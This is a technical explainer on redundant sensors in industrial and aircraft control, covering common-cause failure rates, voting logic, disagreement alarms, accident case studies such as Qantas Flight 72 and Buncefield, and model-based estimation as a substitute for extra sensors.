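Shared failures occur at a rate of βλ, which is 5 × 10⁻⁸ an hour when β is 5 per cent. They therefore outnumber independent double failures by more than 100 to 1. The controller receives a wrong value about 20 times less often than with one thermometer, or once in 45 years on average across the plant's fifty loops.

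Dowell calls the 72-hour limit critical, but Hauge and colleagues found that detected failures often stayed unresolved for longer than the accepted time, which was typically five days. The exact deadline matters less in this example than Dowell suggests. If repairs took 30 days, double failures would still occur at a rate of only 4 × 10⁻⁹ an hour, less than a tenth of the common-cause rate.

Three thermometers offer much less protection if failed ones are never repaired. With no deviation alarm and no testing for ten years, the independent failures rise to about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, and three thermometers are only about three and a half times better than one. Sensors fail without anybody knowing, and the plant gradually goes back to depending on whichever ones still work.

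Dowell's own model is more detailed but gives a similar improvement. It tracks the group of sensors through its possible states, with separate rates for detected drift, undetected drift and signals outside the valid range, and it includes technicians miscalibrating two or three sensors together. He calculates one failure in about 890 years for the group, compared with one in 60 years for a single sensor, a 15-fold improvement. The last step is rough, because he converts an average unavailability into a failure rate as if every group failure stayed hidden until the yearly test. Even so, two different methods give a gain of 15 to 20 times, far less than if the sensors failed independently.

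Improving the sensors also does not make the rest of the loop more reliable. If a loop fails dangerously at a rate of 10⁻⁵ an hour, the lowest that IEC 61511 lets a company assume, a thermometer that fails at 10⁻⁶ an hour causes a tenth of those failures. Fitting three thermometers does not reduce the failures caused by the valve, the software or the people.

### Using the same three thermometers for control and the trip

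These figures make it less attractive to save on sensors by using the same three thermometers for both the median sent to the reactor's controller and the votes for its trip, as in the nuclear arrangement. Dowell says some plants combined control and trip sensors without really analysing the result. He concludes that a shared group can suit a SIL 1 or SIL 2 trip if the plant meets his conditions on repair, power supply and the handling of failed sensors.

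That conclusion may not hold when the sensors themselves cause the upset. If the median is falsely low, at least two thermometers are falsely low, so a 2oo3 trip on the same thermometers cannot act. At 5 × 10⁻⁸ an hour, this would happen about once in 2,300 years, but the company in the example tolerates a runaway reaction only once in 5,000 years. Even if only half of the shared failures made the thermometers read low, the rate would be about once in 4,600 years, which exceeds the limit before runaways from other causes are counted. The reactor should therefore keep at least some of its trip sensors separate from the controller's.

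A plant that shares sensors between control and the trip also has to prevent the controller from counteracting the trip. Dowell requires the control loop to switch to manual when the trip acts, with its valve output set to zero, because the loop might otherwise receive a reading of zero and try to open the valve. On the reactor, zero output could mean no coolant, so the engineers would have to set the output to the safe position for that valve instead.

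### What two sensors can do

Comparing two sensors can reveal a fault but not which sensor has it. As with the 5.5-degree check on the 737 MAX, two sensors are enough only if the system has an acceptable state to fall back on without a trusted reading. The reactor might trip, hold coolant flow at a fixed high rate, or use the higher of the two readings while technicians find the fault. Freezing the valve in place would be a poor choice because the false reading may already have moved it.

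Adding a second thermometer causes more interruptions, because either one can trigger a disagreement. A plant with fifty two-sensor loops should expect about 0.88 disagreements a year, each causing a stop or fallback. That is twice the 0.44 wrong readings a year it would expect with single sensors. The second sensor is worth fitting if the fallback causes little disruption, but harder to justify if each disagreement shuts down a reactor.

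### Setting the disagreement threshold and the delay

A disagreement alarm needs a threshold, which is the difference that counts as abnormal, and a delay, which is how long the difference must last. Dowell's example is a sensor that differs from the median by more than 5 per cent for more than 5 minutes. Those are reasonable starting values, but each process needs its own.

The threshold should be larger than the normal difference between healthy sensors. If each of the reactor's thermometers is accurate to within 1 °C and the temperature varies by another 1 °C between their positions in the tank, two healthy thermometers can differ by 3 °C, so a threshold of 2 °C would cause constant alarms. The threshold should also be no larger than the error the process can tolerate, because the alarm won't go off for anything smaller than the threshold. A threshold of 5 °C would suit this reactor.

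The delay is needed because of random noise. If each reading fluctuates with a standard deviation of 1 °C, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of 1.4 °C and exceeds 5 °C about 0.04 per cent of the time. A computer that compares them once a second would find about 35 such differences a day, even when both sensors are working properly. Requiring the difference to persist for even ten seconds would remove nearly all of them. The delay also has to allow for sensors that respond at different speeds. A thermometer that lags by a minute will read 2 °C low while the reactor warms at 2 °C a minute.

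The longest safe alarm delay depends on what the controller does in the meantime. With median selection, one bad sensor has little effect on the valve, so a five-minute delay does almost no harm. With two sensors, the controller may be acting on the bad one. In the example of the thermometer stuck at 75 °C, a threshold of 5 per cent of a 200-degree range would be 10 °C. The true temperature would take two and a half minutes to reach 85 °C, and the delay would add five more. The alarm would sound at 95 °C, twelve and a half minutes before the temperature reached 120 °C. With a threshold of 5 °C and a delay of one minute, it would sound at about 82 °C.

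Comparing the sensors' readings also makes the trip more reliable, because it reveals some hidden faults. Ottermo and colleagues count sensor comparison as a diagnostic for that reason. It can't help when all the sensors drift together, because their readings still match.

### With one channel out of service

When a sensor is broken or under test, the voting changes in a way that depends on how the logic treats the missing vote.

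| Normal voting | Missing channel counts as "don't trip" | Missing channel counts as "trip" |
|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | No protection | Trips at once |
| 1oo2 | 1oo1 | Trips at once |
| 2oo2 | Cannot trip | 1oo1 |
| 2oo3 | 2oo2 | 1oo2 |

A 2oo3 trip with one thermometer stuck low works as a 2oo2 trip. If the fault lasted the full year between tests, the trip's PFDavg would be 0.0088, twice that of a single working thermometer and more than four times the reactor's allowance. If the fault is detected, the logic can count the failed channel as a vote to trip, so that either remaining thermometer can shut down the plant. This keeps the protection but leaves the plant exposed to a false trip until the thermometer is repaired. Most plants could accept that risk for a three-day repair.

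The controller needs a similar plan. If a broken cable drops one reading to the bottom of its range, the median of three becomes the lower of the two good readings, which is still usable. After a second broken cable, the median is a false low value. The software therefore has to discard invalid readings before it selects a value, and Dowell lists this among his conditions.

Engineers disagree about what to do with the two remaining readings. In the forum thread *recommendation for 3 transmitter measurement*, one contributor reports that General Electric's power plant controls average them, and describes a trip or controlled shutdown as a common response to a second failure. A forum post is weak evidence of what a company does, but the choice matters. If both remaining thermometers read 80 and one then sticks at 60, the average falls to 70 and the controller cuts the cooling. Using the higher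 reading would be safer for this reactor, while the lower reading would be safer for a process where low temperature is the danger.

### What the extra sensors cost

The purchase price is often the smallest part of the cost. Three thermometers need three sets of cables and computer inputs, and technicians have to calibrate all of them. Together they also break three times as often as one, so across fifty loops technicians would find about 1.3 faults of the kind counted here each year instead of 0.44, although far fewer would reach the controller. Every comparison between thermometers can also raise a nuisance alarm, and operators who see too many will stop taking them seriously.

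Lost production can outweigh all of that. Lundteigen (2007) explains that the PDS method counts production lost to false trips and to stops while the safety system is under repair. False trips alone can settle the choice between 1oo2 and 2oo3, as an example with invented prices shows. Suppose a thermometer costs $5,000 to install, lasts ten years and needs $500 of calibration a year, for a total of $1,000 a year. With the Kenexis rates and a β of 5 per cent, a 1oo2 arrangement causes 0.079 false trips a year and a 2oo3 arrangement causes 0.002. The third thermometer pays for itself if a false trip costs more than about $13,000, and many plants lose more than that in an hour of lost production.

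The same reasoning applies to control loops. McMillan notes that a batch of a biological drug is often worth more than a million dollars, and that companies risk it to save a few thousand on electrodes. He also argues that three sensors can reduce maintenance, because comparing them shows which one needs attention and avoids calibrating the others unnecessarily. His advice is specific to measurements whose errors can ruin a batch, break an environmental limit or stop the plant, so it does not justify three sensors on a loop that fills a water tank.

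Kenexis recommends a single device wherever it can meet the targets for both safety and false trips. Where it can't, the extra sensors need not all be new. Ian Gibson, another contributor to Control Global, describes a 1oo1 trip that shut the plant down too often. He changed it to 2oo3 without buying any sensors by letting different kinds of device vote together, and he expects this mix to reduce common-cause failures as well.

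## How redundant sensors still fail

Extra sensors fail to protect a system when one cause makes most of them wrong together, when the selection logic passes on a false value, or when the backup does not work. Investigators have documented all three in service. Their reports are weak evidence of how often redundancy fails, because nobody investigates the many flights and shifts on which a second sensor exposed a fault. If a single sensor would have done no better in a given event, that event shows a limit of redundancy but is not a reason to fit fewer sensors.

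### When the false readings agree

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 of XL Airways Germany stalled and crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan, killing all seven people on board. BEA's *Accident on 27 November 2008 off the coast of Canet-Plage (66)* (2010) is the official account, and Albright's *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA* reproduces many of its findings. The A320 has three angle-of-attack vanes. Its flight computers use the vanes' readings to lower the nose before the wings can stall, even if the pilot is pulling back.

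Three days before the flight, workers rinsed dust off the freshly painted aircraft without fitting the vane covers that the cleaning procedure called for. Water got into vanes 1 and 2 and froze about 20 minutes after takeoff. Vane 3 kept working, but the other two stuck within two minutes of each other, at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, which were normal angles for cruising flight.

The aircraft was about to return to its owner at the end of a lease. *Hands across the sea* (2011), a BEA paper on the investigation, notes that the crew were demonstrating the low-speed protection rather than checking it. They slowed down at about 3,000 feet and waited for it to act, although Airbus's manual specifies 14,000 feet for this test. The protection never acted because the computers were using readings from two vanes frozen at a cruising angle. The stall warning sounded at 99 knots, and the recording ended 62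 seconds later.

The frozen vanes were only part of the cause. The low altitude left little room to recover, and the automatic trim had moved the stabilizer fully nose-up without anyone correcting it.

If the A320 had used only vane 1 or vane 2, the crew would have been just as unprotected. Vane 3 alone would probably have triggered the protection, but nobody could have known beforehand to choose it. Vane 3's reading did reach the crew through the stall warning, which sounded at roughly the correct angle. BEA took this as evidence that the vane was working.

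Six years later, the same kind of fault had the opposite effect on a Lufthansa A321, a longer version of the A320. According to an interim report by the German accident investigation bureau (BFU, 2015), the aircraft left Bilbao on 5 November 2014 with 109 people on board, and vanes 1 and 2 froze at about 4.5 degrees during the climb.

That angle was harmless at first, but the protection's threshold falls as an aircraft approaches the speed of sound. By the time the A321 reached 67.5 per cent of that speed, the threshold was down to 4.2 degrees. The autopilot was still on, and it disengages by itself only when the reading is a full degree above the threshold. When the co-pilot switched the autopilot off because the speed display looked wrong, the protection acted at once.

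The nose dropped from 4.5 degrees above the horizon to 3.5 degrees below it, and the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute while the co-pilot pulled back on the stick. The captain took over, pulled the stick all the way back and levelled off about 4,000 feet lower. About a minute after the dive began, the computers rejected vane 3, the only one working.

They did so because they looked for a faulty vane by comparing each reading with the mean of all three, according to BFU. Suppose two vanes are stuck at 4.5 degrees and the true angle is 1.5. The mean is 3.5, so each frozen vane differs from it by 1 degree and the working vane by 2. In general, if two vanes share an error e, the working vane differs from the mean by 2e/3 and the frozen vanes by e/3, so the working vane always crosses the rejection threshold first. Comparing with the median would not help, because two vanes frozen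 at the same angle would match it exactly.

For almost an hour, the captain had to hold the stick more than halfway back to stay level. The aircraft had automatically sent all three readings to the airline's technicians, who exchanged messages with the crew. They first suggested switching off the unit that processes vane 3, if necessary, which changed nothing because the computers had already excluded its readings. Then they realized that vanes 1 and 2 might be frozen. The crew switched off unit 2, the flight computers switched to a backup mode without the protection, and the controls behaved normally again.

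An aircraft that used only vane 1 or only vane 2 would have dived in the same way, and the technicians would have had nothing to compare the frozen reading with. The third vane helped people on the ground find the fault, although it did not help the computers.

Airbus then told A320-family crews to switch off two of the three units if this happened, and warned that even full back stick might not stop the nose from dropping. EASA made the procedure mandatory in December 2014. The manufacturer examined the Bilbao vanes with the BFU present and found no contamination or damage that would explain why they had stuck.

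Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Proposes Fix For Freezing 737 AOA Sensors* that the FAA proposed a rule in August 2026 on frozen angle-of-attack vanes. The rule covers certain 737-300, -400 and -500 aircraft, 133 of them registered in the United States, but not the 737 MAX or 737 NG. False stall warnings on the MD-90, a different airliner with related sensors, prompted the proposal. An earlier FAA rule dealt with the same problem on certain 737-200 and -200C aircraft.

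Heavy moisture on the ground can get into a vane's pivot and freeze there before or during flight, and some of these sensors do not produce enough heat to prevent it. The left and right vanes are exposed to the same moisture, so the second vane helps only when water freezes in one and not the other. The FAA therefore wants heaters on both vanes, with repeated tests, rather than a third vane. Ryan gives a cost of $2,125 per aircraft for the heaters, plus as much as $109,883 for related changes on some aircraft.

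### When the selection logic lets a bad value through

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when its flight computers pushed the nose down twice in under three minutes. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. The main source is the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011).

The aircraft, an Airbus A330, had three vanes, each feeding its own air data unit. Unit 1 began sending brief false values marked as valid, probably because it was attaching the value of one measurement to the label of another.

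The flight computers used the median of the three units for most measurements, but not for angle of attack. Vane 1 is on the left side of the nose, while vanes 2 and 3 are close together on the right. If the aircraft flies slightly sideways, vanes 2 and 3 can both be wrong by a similar amount and outvote vane 1. Airbus therefore used the average of units 1 and 2, with these safeguards:

1. The computer compares each unit with the median 25 times a second. If one differs by more than a set amount for over 1 second, the computer rejects it for the rest of the flight.
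2. As soon as unit 1 or unit 2 differs from the median by too much, the computer holds the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
3. When the 1.2 seconds are up, the computer takes one fresh average of units 1 and 2. It does not compare this value with unit 3, and it does not limit the size of the jump.
4. The computer then goes back to normal operation, in which the average can change only gradually.

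These rules cope with one spike, because the spike is over before the hold ends. They also cope with a lasting fault, because the computer rejects the unit after 1 second and then averages the other two. But if one spike ends within a second and another is present when the hold ends, the computer takes the second spike as a true reading. Airbus reproduced the first dive in a simulator using this sequence:

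| Time from first spike | Unit 1 | Value the computer uses |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 2.3° | 2.3°, the average of units 1 and 2 |
| 0 seconds | False spike | 2.3°, held |
| Within 1 second | Normal again, so not rejected | 2.3°, held |
| 1.2 seconds | Second spike, 50.6° | 26°, the average of 50.6° and 2.3° |
| 1.6 seconds | Normal again | Falls gradually from 26° |

The limit on how fast the value could change was meant to block false jumps, but it also slowed the return to the true value after a false one got through. The computer moved the elevator 10 degrees in the nose-down direction, and for about 1.8 seconds the pilots' stick inputs had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

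The A330 also had three main flight computers. After the first dive, computer 1 detected a fault in its own commands and gave up control of the elevators. Computer 2 was in charge when more spikes arrived, and it pushed the nose down again because it used the same logic. Spare computers protect against a broken computer but not against a mistake in the software they share.

The median would have stayed at about 2.3 degrees throughout, but Airbus had a sound reason for not using it. During a test flight in December 1991, the two right-hand vanes were briefly wrong together, and the computers rejected the correct left-hand one. Airbus redesigned the logic to prevent this and added the 1.2-second hold. The new logic could handle two vanes that agreed on a wrong value, but it let a single faulty unit cause a dive.

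Airbus wrongly concluded in its safety assessment that only a simultaneous failure of two air data units could cause such a dive, with a probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour. The units' manufacturer had not listed repeated, undetected spikes as a possible failure. Airbus knew that spikes could occur on many flights, but had seen very few on any one flight.

With unit 1 alone and no filtering, the computers would have received every spike, whereas the flight would have been uneventful if they had used only unit 2 or unit 3. The wider record supports the three-unit design. ATSB knew of only one such dive in more than 28 million flight hours, although spikes occurred on many other flights. That rate, about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, exceeds Airbus's own target by a factor of 36, but an estimate based on one event is rough.

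Averaging may also have made the dive worse than using the raw value. The computers switched to a backup mode if the angle they used was above 30 degrees, and that mode removed the protection responsible for 4 of the 10 degrees of elevator movement. The false reading of 50.6 degrees would have triggered the switch, but the average was 26 degrees, so the protection stayed active.

ATSB (2011) reports that Airbus repaired the Qantas fault by removing the 1.2-second hold and adding a check that rejects a unit whose readings oscillate. Crews had to switch off a faulty unit by hand until the new software was ready. Because a test with one spike would not have found the fault, engineers who write a selector with a timer should test it with faults that repeat just before, exactly when and just after the timer ends.

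### When the backup does not work

At Buncefield in 2005, the tank's level gauge was stuck and its independent high-level switch did not work because it was missing a padlock. The COMAH Competent Authority found that the gauge had stuck 14 times since it was serviced that August.

The tank would have overflowed in the same way with the gauge alone. A single working switch would have protected the depot better than the two devices it had, because it would have closed the inlet valves before the tank overflowed. A backup that doesn't work may even be worse than none, since people may tolerate a sticking gauge more readily when they believe a switch will stop an overflow.

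The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005, which the US Chemical Safety Board investigated, killed 15 people and injured 180. During a start-up, operators pumped liquid into a 170-foot distillation tower for more than three hours without drawing enough off. Near the end, the level was about 158 feet, but the control room instrument showed about 8 feet.

The instrument covered only the bottom few feet of the tower and measured the level by weighing a metal cylinder hanging in the liquid. As the liquid rises around the cylinder, it buoys the cylinder up, so the cylinder seems to weigh less. Once the liquid covers the cylinder, the reading depends only on the liquid's density. Heating made the liquid less dense, so the displayed level fell while the real level climbed.

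A separate high-level alarm failed to sound, and the sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, was too dirty to read. Workers had not completed the instrument and alarm checks that the refinery required before start-up.

The level transmitter alone would have misled the operators in the same way, so the extra instruments did not cause the accident. Two more transmitters of the same type and range would have given the same wrong reading, and so would their median. A working high-level alarm might not have been enough either, because the transmitter's own alarm had sounded hours earlier and the operators, who were used to exceeding that level during start-ups, kept filling. A working switch that automatically stopped the feed would have protected the tower much better.

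### Different sensors and separate connections

Redundant channels should share as few parts and conditions as possible. If the reactor's three thermometers sit in one metal pocket in the tank wall, deposits on the pocket can make all three read low. Putting each thermometer in its own pocket in a different part of the tank would reduce that risk. The readings would then differ more in normal operation, so the disagreement alarm would need a wider threshold.

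Pressure and level instruments often connect to a vessel through a small pipe called a tap. If three pressure transmitters share a tap and it plugs, all three will keep showing the pressure trapped behind the blockage. Separate taps solve this, unless the process fluid is likely to plug all of them at about the same rate.

A complete failure of a shared power supply is relatively safe because the system detects it. A shared input card can be more dangerous. Suppose all three thermometers feed one card, which drifts until it reads low by 5 per cent of the 200-degree range. All three readings are then 10 °C too low, and the reactor settles at 90 °C instead of 80 °C. If each thermometer had its own card, the median would exclude the error from a single faulty card. The cables should also take different routes so that one fire or excavation can't cut them all.

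Separating sensors offers little protection against rain, wash water or anything else that reaches all of them. Using sensors that work on different principles, which engineers call diversity, offers more. In a mix of thermocouples and resistance thermometers, for example, a weakness in one type is less likely to affect the whole group.

Instruments that look different can still depend on the same assumption. At Texas City, a transmitter that measured the pressure of the liquid column would also have relied on an assumed density. If the liquid was 20 per cent lighter than assumed, such a transmitter covering the whole tower would have shown 126 feet when the level was 158. That is a large error, but the reading would still have been far above 8 feet. The wider range would have helped more than the different method of measurement. A radar gauge, which times reflections from the surface, would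 also have avoided the density problem, though foam can interfere with its readings.

Diversity also makes a plant harder to maintain. Technicians need more spare parts and more procedures, and sensors that respond at different speeds will disagree whenever the temperature changes quickly. Diversity does not make up for poor maintenance either. Buncefield had two different devices, and they failed for unrelated reasons.

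### Staggered calibration

If one technician calibrates all three thermometers on the same day against a faulty reference, all three may read 5 °C low. The median will be 5 °C low too, and no disagreement alarm will sound.

If technicians calibrate one of the three thermometers every four months, the first bad calibration leaves that sensor 5 °C below the other two. The median barely changes, and comparing the readings afterward will reveal the error. Using a different technician and reference each time makes the same mistake less likely to affect all three.

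Redundant sensors reveal an error only if somebody investigates why their readings differ. If the latest calibration of one of three thermometers was wrong, a technician who trusts it may decide that the other two have drifted and adjust them to match. All three would then have the same error, and each would have a record of passing calibration. An incorrect written procedure can also mislead several careful technicians in turn.

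Some jobs cannot be staggered. Workers wash the whole aircraft at once, so at Perpignan the vanes depended on covers for protection. A sensible rule for such jobs is to have a second person confirm that the covers are on before the work starts and off when it ends, because a cover left in place disables a vane just as ice does.

### Proof tests

A proof test is a planned check that a safety device still works. The best tests cover the whole path, from the process to the valve or alarm. At a tank, a technician could raise the high-level switch's float and confirm that the inlet valve closes. Sending a false signal to the control computer would test the valve but not the switch.

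The test also has to leave the device working, and the Buncefield switch could not work without its padlock. Suppose technicians accidentally leave a trip sensor disabled after one test in 200, and nobody notices until the next test. This error alone gives the trip a 0.005 chance of failing when needed, however often they test. For the single thermometer in the earlier calculations, random faults add 0.0044 with yearly tests, for a total of 0.0094. Monthly tests cut the random part to about 0.0004, but the total is still 0.0054, well above the reactor's limit of 0.002.

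Having a second technician check that the sensor is back in service can solve that problem, but more frequent testing can't. If the checker catches nine out of ten mistakes, the chance of failure from disabled sensors falls to 0.0005, and the total with monthly tests is about 0.0009.

A device can also pass its test and fail in service. The Bilbao vanes showed no defect on the ground, presumably because the ice had melted. The Texas City transmitter might have passed a test at normal levels with a liquid of the expected density. Tests should reproduce the conditions in which the device has to work, such as cold, heat, an unusual liquid density or a tank filled beyond the normal range. Where that is impractical, the FAA's proposal suggests preventing the condition and continuing to test. PolicyRisk's *FAA Fixes Boeing 737s' Frozen Sensors Causing Fake Stall Freakouts* (2026), a summary of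 the proposal, puts the cost of each repeat test at $85 per aircraft.

### Alarms when sensors disagree

Disagreement is often the only sign that a group of sensors has gone wrong. The system should report it even when a clear majority of the sensors agree, because agreement does not make them correct, as Military & Aerospace Electronics points out. On the A330, the computers could reject an air data unit without warning the crew.

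When sensors disagree, the alarm should show all the readings rather than name one sensor as faulty. An operator who sees "Thermometer 3 failed" may ignore thermometer 3, which would be the only correct one if it reads 95 °C and the other two are stuck at 80 °C. A message such as "80, 80, 95: check all three" is about as short. While technicians investigate, operators should treat the more dangerous reading as possibly correct, and they could reduce the feed to gain time.

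The history of each reading also helps reveal a faulty sensor. The frozen Bilbao vanes gave a constant value for about an hour and a half, which should look odd when plotted beside readings from a third vane that keeps moving.

To keep operators from dismissing these alarms, a plant should count how many turn out to be real, and fix the thermometer or the threshold if most are not.

### Running with a channel bypassed

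Technicians often have to bypass a channel (take it out of the vote) to test or repair it. Redundancy makes this much safer. If the reactor's trip relies on one thermometer and technicians bypass it for three days in a year, the trip is unavailable for 72 of 8,760 hours. That adds 0.0082 to its average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg), about four times the reactor's allowance.

With two-out-of-three (2oo3) voting and the bypassed channel counted as "don't trip", the remaining pair has an average failure probability of 0.0088, so three days of bypass add only about 0.00007 over the year. This assumes the bypass ends after three days, but field data on how long repairs stay open make that doubtful.

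A workable set of rules for the reactor would be:

1. Bypass only one channel at a time, and use a key or software lock that prevents a second bypass.
2. Compare all the readings before choosing the channel, and don't assume that the odd one out is faulty.
3. Show the bypass on the operators' screen for as long as it lasts, and mention it at every shift change.
4. Set a time limit in advance. When it expires, either restore the channel, count it as a vote to trip, or shut the reactor down.
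5. Do not start up the reactor with a bypass in place, because temperatures and levels are then at their least predictable.
6. Have a second person confirm that the channel is back in service and agrees with the others.

The third and fourth rules can conflict with production, and a manager under pressure can extend a time limit with a signature. Requiring approval from someone outside the production team makes such extensions harder but can't prevent them.

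Engineers also need to test the selection logic with each channel missing. After the Qantas flight, Airbus reviewed how the A330's computers handled other measurements and found several more weaknesses in their response to repeated spikes. The ATSB reports that none was significant and that all arose only when one of the three units was already unavailable.

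## What can stand in for a second sensor

A second sensor may be impossible to fit, cost more than the fault it guards against, or ice up at the same time as the first. Engineers can instead compare the reading with a value calculated from other measurements, a method called analytical redundancy. They can also limit the harm a bad reading can do, or decide in advance how the controller will operate without the sensor.

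The difference between the reading and the estimate is the residual. The software acts when the residual exceeds a threshold for a set time, as it does when it compares two real sensors. The threshold usually has to be higher, because the estimate contains the errors of every measurement and assumption that went into it.

### A heat balance for the reactor

The simplest estimates come from balance equations, which rely on the fact that energy and material have to go somewhere. In the running example, 5 kg of water a second flows through the reactor's jacket, entering at 52 °C and leaving at 58 °C. Warming a kilogram of water by one degree takes 4.18 kJ, so the coolant removes

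5 × 4.18 × (58 − 52) ≈ 125 kW

All this heat crosses the tank wall, which transfers 5 kW for each kelvin (K, the same size as a degree Celsius) that the reactor is hotter than the coolant. The reactor must therefore be about 25 K above the mean coolant temperature of 55 °C, or near 80 °C. If the transmitter reads 70 °C, the 10 K residual makes that reading suspect.

The least reliable part of the estimate is the figure of 5 kW per kelvin, which falls as deposits build up on the wall (fouling). If fouling has cut heat transfer by 10 per cent, the reactor has to be 27.9 K above the coolant, at 82.9 °C, to lose the same heat, and the estimate is about 2.8 K too low. A transmitter that also reads 2.8 K low would match the estimate exactly. Sensor errors smaller than this cannot be distinguished from fouling.

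The coolant instruments add their own errors. An outlet thermometer that reads 0.5 °C low lowers the estimate by 2.3 K, because the calculation depends on a small temperature difference. A flowmeter that reads 5 per cent low lowers it by another 1.3 K. With fouling and both instrument errors, the estimate is about 6.3 K low, so a threshold of 7 K would avoid false alarms from this combination.

That is still tight enough to be useful. Suppose the transmitter sticks at 75 °C while the reactor warms from 80 °C at 2 °C a minute. If the estimate is accurate and the delay is one minute, the alarm sounds after two minutes, at 84 °C. If the estimate is 6.3 K low, the alarm sounds after about five minutes, at 90 °C, 15 minutes before the reactor reaches 120 °C. These times assume that the software adjusts the heat-transfer figure for coolant flow, since slower coolant removes heat from the wall less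 effectively.

A large residual doesn't show which instrument is wrong. A coolant outlet thermometer that reads 2.1 °C too high would produce the same 10 K gap even if the transmitter were accurate. Engineers can narrow down the cause by comparing the heat the coolant picks up with the heat the feed should release. In steady running, a mismatch points to the coolant instruments or the feed data. If the two match, the likely causes are the transmitter and fouling. Fouling usually builds up over weeks, so a sudden residual suggests the transmitter, but a slow one could come from either until someone checks with another thermometer.

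### Observers

An observer is a model that runs alongside the plant, receives the same commands, and continually corrects itself from measurements. For the reactor's temperature it could take this form:

rate of change of estimate = (heat released − heat removed) / heat capacity + L × (reading − estimate)

The first part predicts how fast the reactor should warm or cool, so an observer is more useful than a steady balance when conditions are changing. The second part pulls the estimate towards the reading, and L sets how strongly. *Active Fault Tolerant Control of Grid-Connected DER* (2018), a paper on electrical generation equipment, gives the general form for several variables and requires an L that makes the observer stable, so that the residual goes to zero when there is no fault.

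The correction can also hide a fault. Suppose an error in the model would fade by itself at a rate a, and the transmitter suddenly starts reading low by an amount f. The residual starts at size f and shrinks to f × a / (a + L). If L = 4a, a 10 K fault leaves a residual of only 2 K and an estimate that is 8 K too low. An alarm with a long delay could miss the fault. A slow drift is even harder to catch because it never produces the large initial residual.

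Setting L to zero would avoid this, but then nothing would correct the model's errors. It is usually better to correct the observer with the coolant measurements and leave out the suspect transmitter.

Several observers can separate faults that look alike. *Design of Linear Residual Generators for Combined Fault Detection and Estimation* (2025) uses two on a simulated chemical reactor. The first estimates a drift in an analytical sensor and treats a coolant fault and uncertainty in the reaction rate as disturbances. The second estimates the coolant fault and treats the sensor drift as a disturbance. The first observer assumes that the sensor error grows at a constant rate. A stuck reading does not fit this assumption, so a plant where stuck readings are a concern would need to test for them separately.

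### Estimators fitted to data

Without a good model, engineers can fit an estimator to past readings. In *Sensor Diagnosis for Fuel and Emissions Monitoring in Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles*, Dahiya and Gupta (2026) fitted one to 217 steady operating points from a 12-litre diesel engine. They added artificial faults to the readings and tested the system at engine speeds they had left out of the fitting.

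The faulty sensor can be hard to identify because a bad reading also spoils the predictions for healthy sensors that use it as an input, so the largest residual may belong to a healthy sensor. Dahiya and Gupta's method replaces a suspect reading with an estimate and checks whether the model then predicts another sensor's reading better. The system issued a diagnosis for 77.3 per cent of the faulty groups of readings, and 92.1 per cent of those diagnoses were right about both the sensor and the type of fault. The simpler method of choosing the sensor with the largest adjusted error did almost as well, at 91.8 per cent.

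The system also reported faults in 6.7 per cent of healthy groups. If only 100 groups in 10,000 contained a fault, it would report about 77 of those and 663 of the healthy ones, so about nine in ten reports would be false. In the tests, all the false reports came from one of the seven sets of held-out engine speeds, so more data at those speeds might remove most of them.

The system also handled unfamiliar faults poorly. Its fitting data included no stuck readings, and it misreported more than 90 per cent of the groups with such readings as one of the five fault types it had been fitted to recognise. Dahiya and Gupta point out that physical changes in the engine can also raise alarms.

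They also measured the effect of replacing sensor readings with estimates. With faults in 1 per cent of operating hours, replacing only the suspect fuel readings cut the average error in calculated carbon dioxide emissions by 83.8 per cent. Replacing every fuel reading made the error more than six times as large as replacing none. A healthy sensor was far more accurate than its estimate, so the software should switch to the estimate only when there is good evidence of a fault.

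### When the estimate follows the suspect sensor

An estimate is not an independent check if it uses the suspect reading as an input, even indirectly. A plant's control system may store a smoothed copy of the transmitter's reading under another name, and an estimator fitted to data will readily use that copy because it predicts the transmitter's reading so well. Engineers can test for this by adding 10 °C to the recorded transmitter readings and to everything calculated from them, then rerunning the estimator to check that the estimate does not change.

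That test does not catch an error introduced during fitting. Suppose the engineers worked out the reactor's heat transfer using its own transmitter, which read 75 °C when the reactor was at 80 °C. They would have divided 125 kW by 20 K and got 6.3 kW per kelvin. The heat balance would then give 75 °C whenever the reactor was at 80 °C under the same load, matching the faulty transmitter.

Updating the heat-transfer figure every week to allow for fouling creates the same problem. A transmitter that drifts low by 5 °C a year moves only 0.1 °C in a week, and each update absorbs the change. A transmitter drifting low makes heat transfer appear to improve, so if that happens when nobody has cleaned the wall, the sensor is a more likely explanation. Updating the figure with a separately calibrated thermometer avoids the problem.

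Records from a well-controlled reactor also cover too narrow a range, because nearly all of them are at 80 °C. An estimator that always gives about 80 °C would score well on such data, but if the reactor reached 90 °C, it would make a correct transmitter look faulty. The data therefore need to include start-ups, shutdowns and deliberate tests at other temperatures.

### Estimated angle of attack and airspeed

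Aircraft designers have studied these methods for decades because ice, water and washing can disable several external sensors at once. *Reliable Dual-Redundant Sensor Failure Detection and Identification* (Deckert, Desai and colleagues, 1978) describes work for NASA on identifying a failed sensor on the F-8 research aircraft with only two sensors of each kind. An estimate from other instruments can help identify which of the two is wrong.

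*Model-Based Techniques for Virtual Sensing of Longitudinal Flight Parameters* (Hardier, Seren and Ezerzere, 2015), a study from the French laboratory ONERA and Airbus, tested two estimators on data from an A340-600. One was a Kalman filter, a kind of observer that sets its corrections according to the uncertainty in the model and the measurements. This filter stopped using a measurement once the residuals showed a fault. The other estimator used the forces on the aircraft, without using the measured angle of attack or airspeed. The table gives the estimation errors on a real flight of more than an hour, after the researchers added constant errors to the measurements.

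| Estimator | Faulty measurements | Angle-of-attack error | Airspeed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter | One | Under 0.75° | Under 10 knots |
| Kalman filter | Both | Up to 1° | Up to 15 knots |
| Force-based | One | Under 0.5° | Under 5 knots |
| Force-based | Both | Under 1° | Under 15 knots |

These are good results for a simplified model of the aircraft. But in a simulation with a vertical gust, the force-based airspeed was off by as much as 40 knots when both measurements had failed. A sudden constant error is also easier to detect than a vane that freezes in level flight, so detection within a second in these tests is weak evidence of how quickly the method would detect icing.

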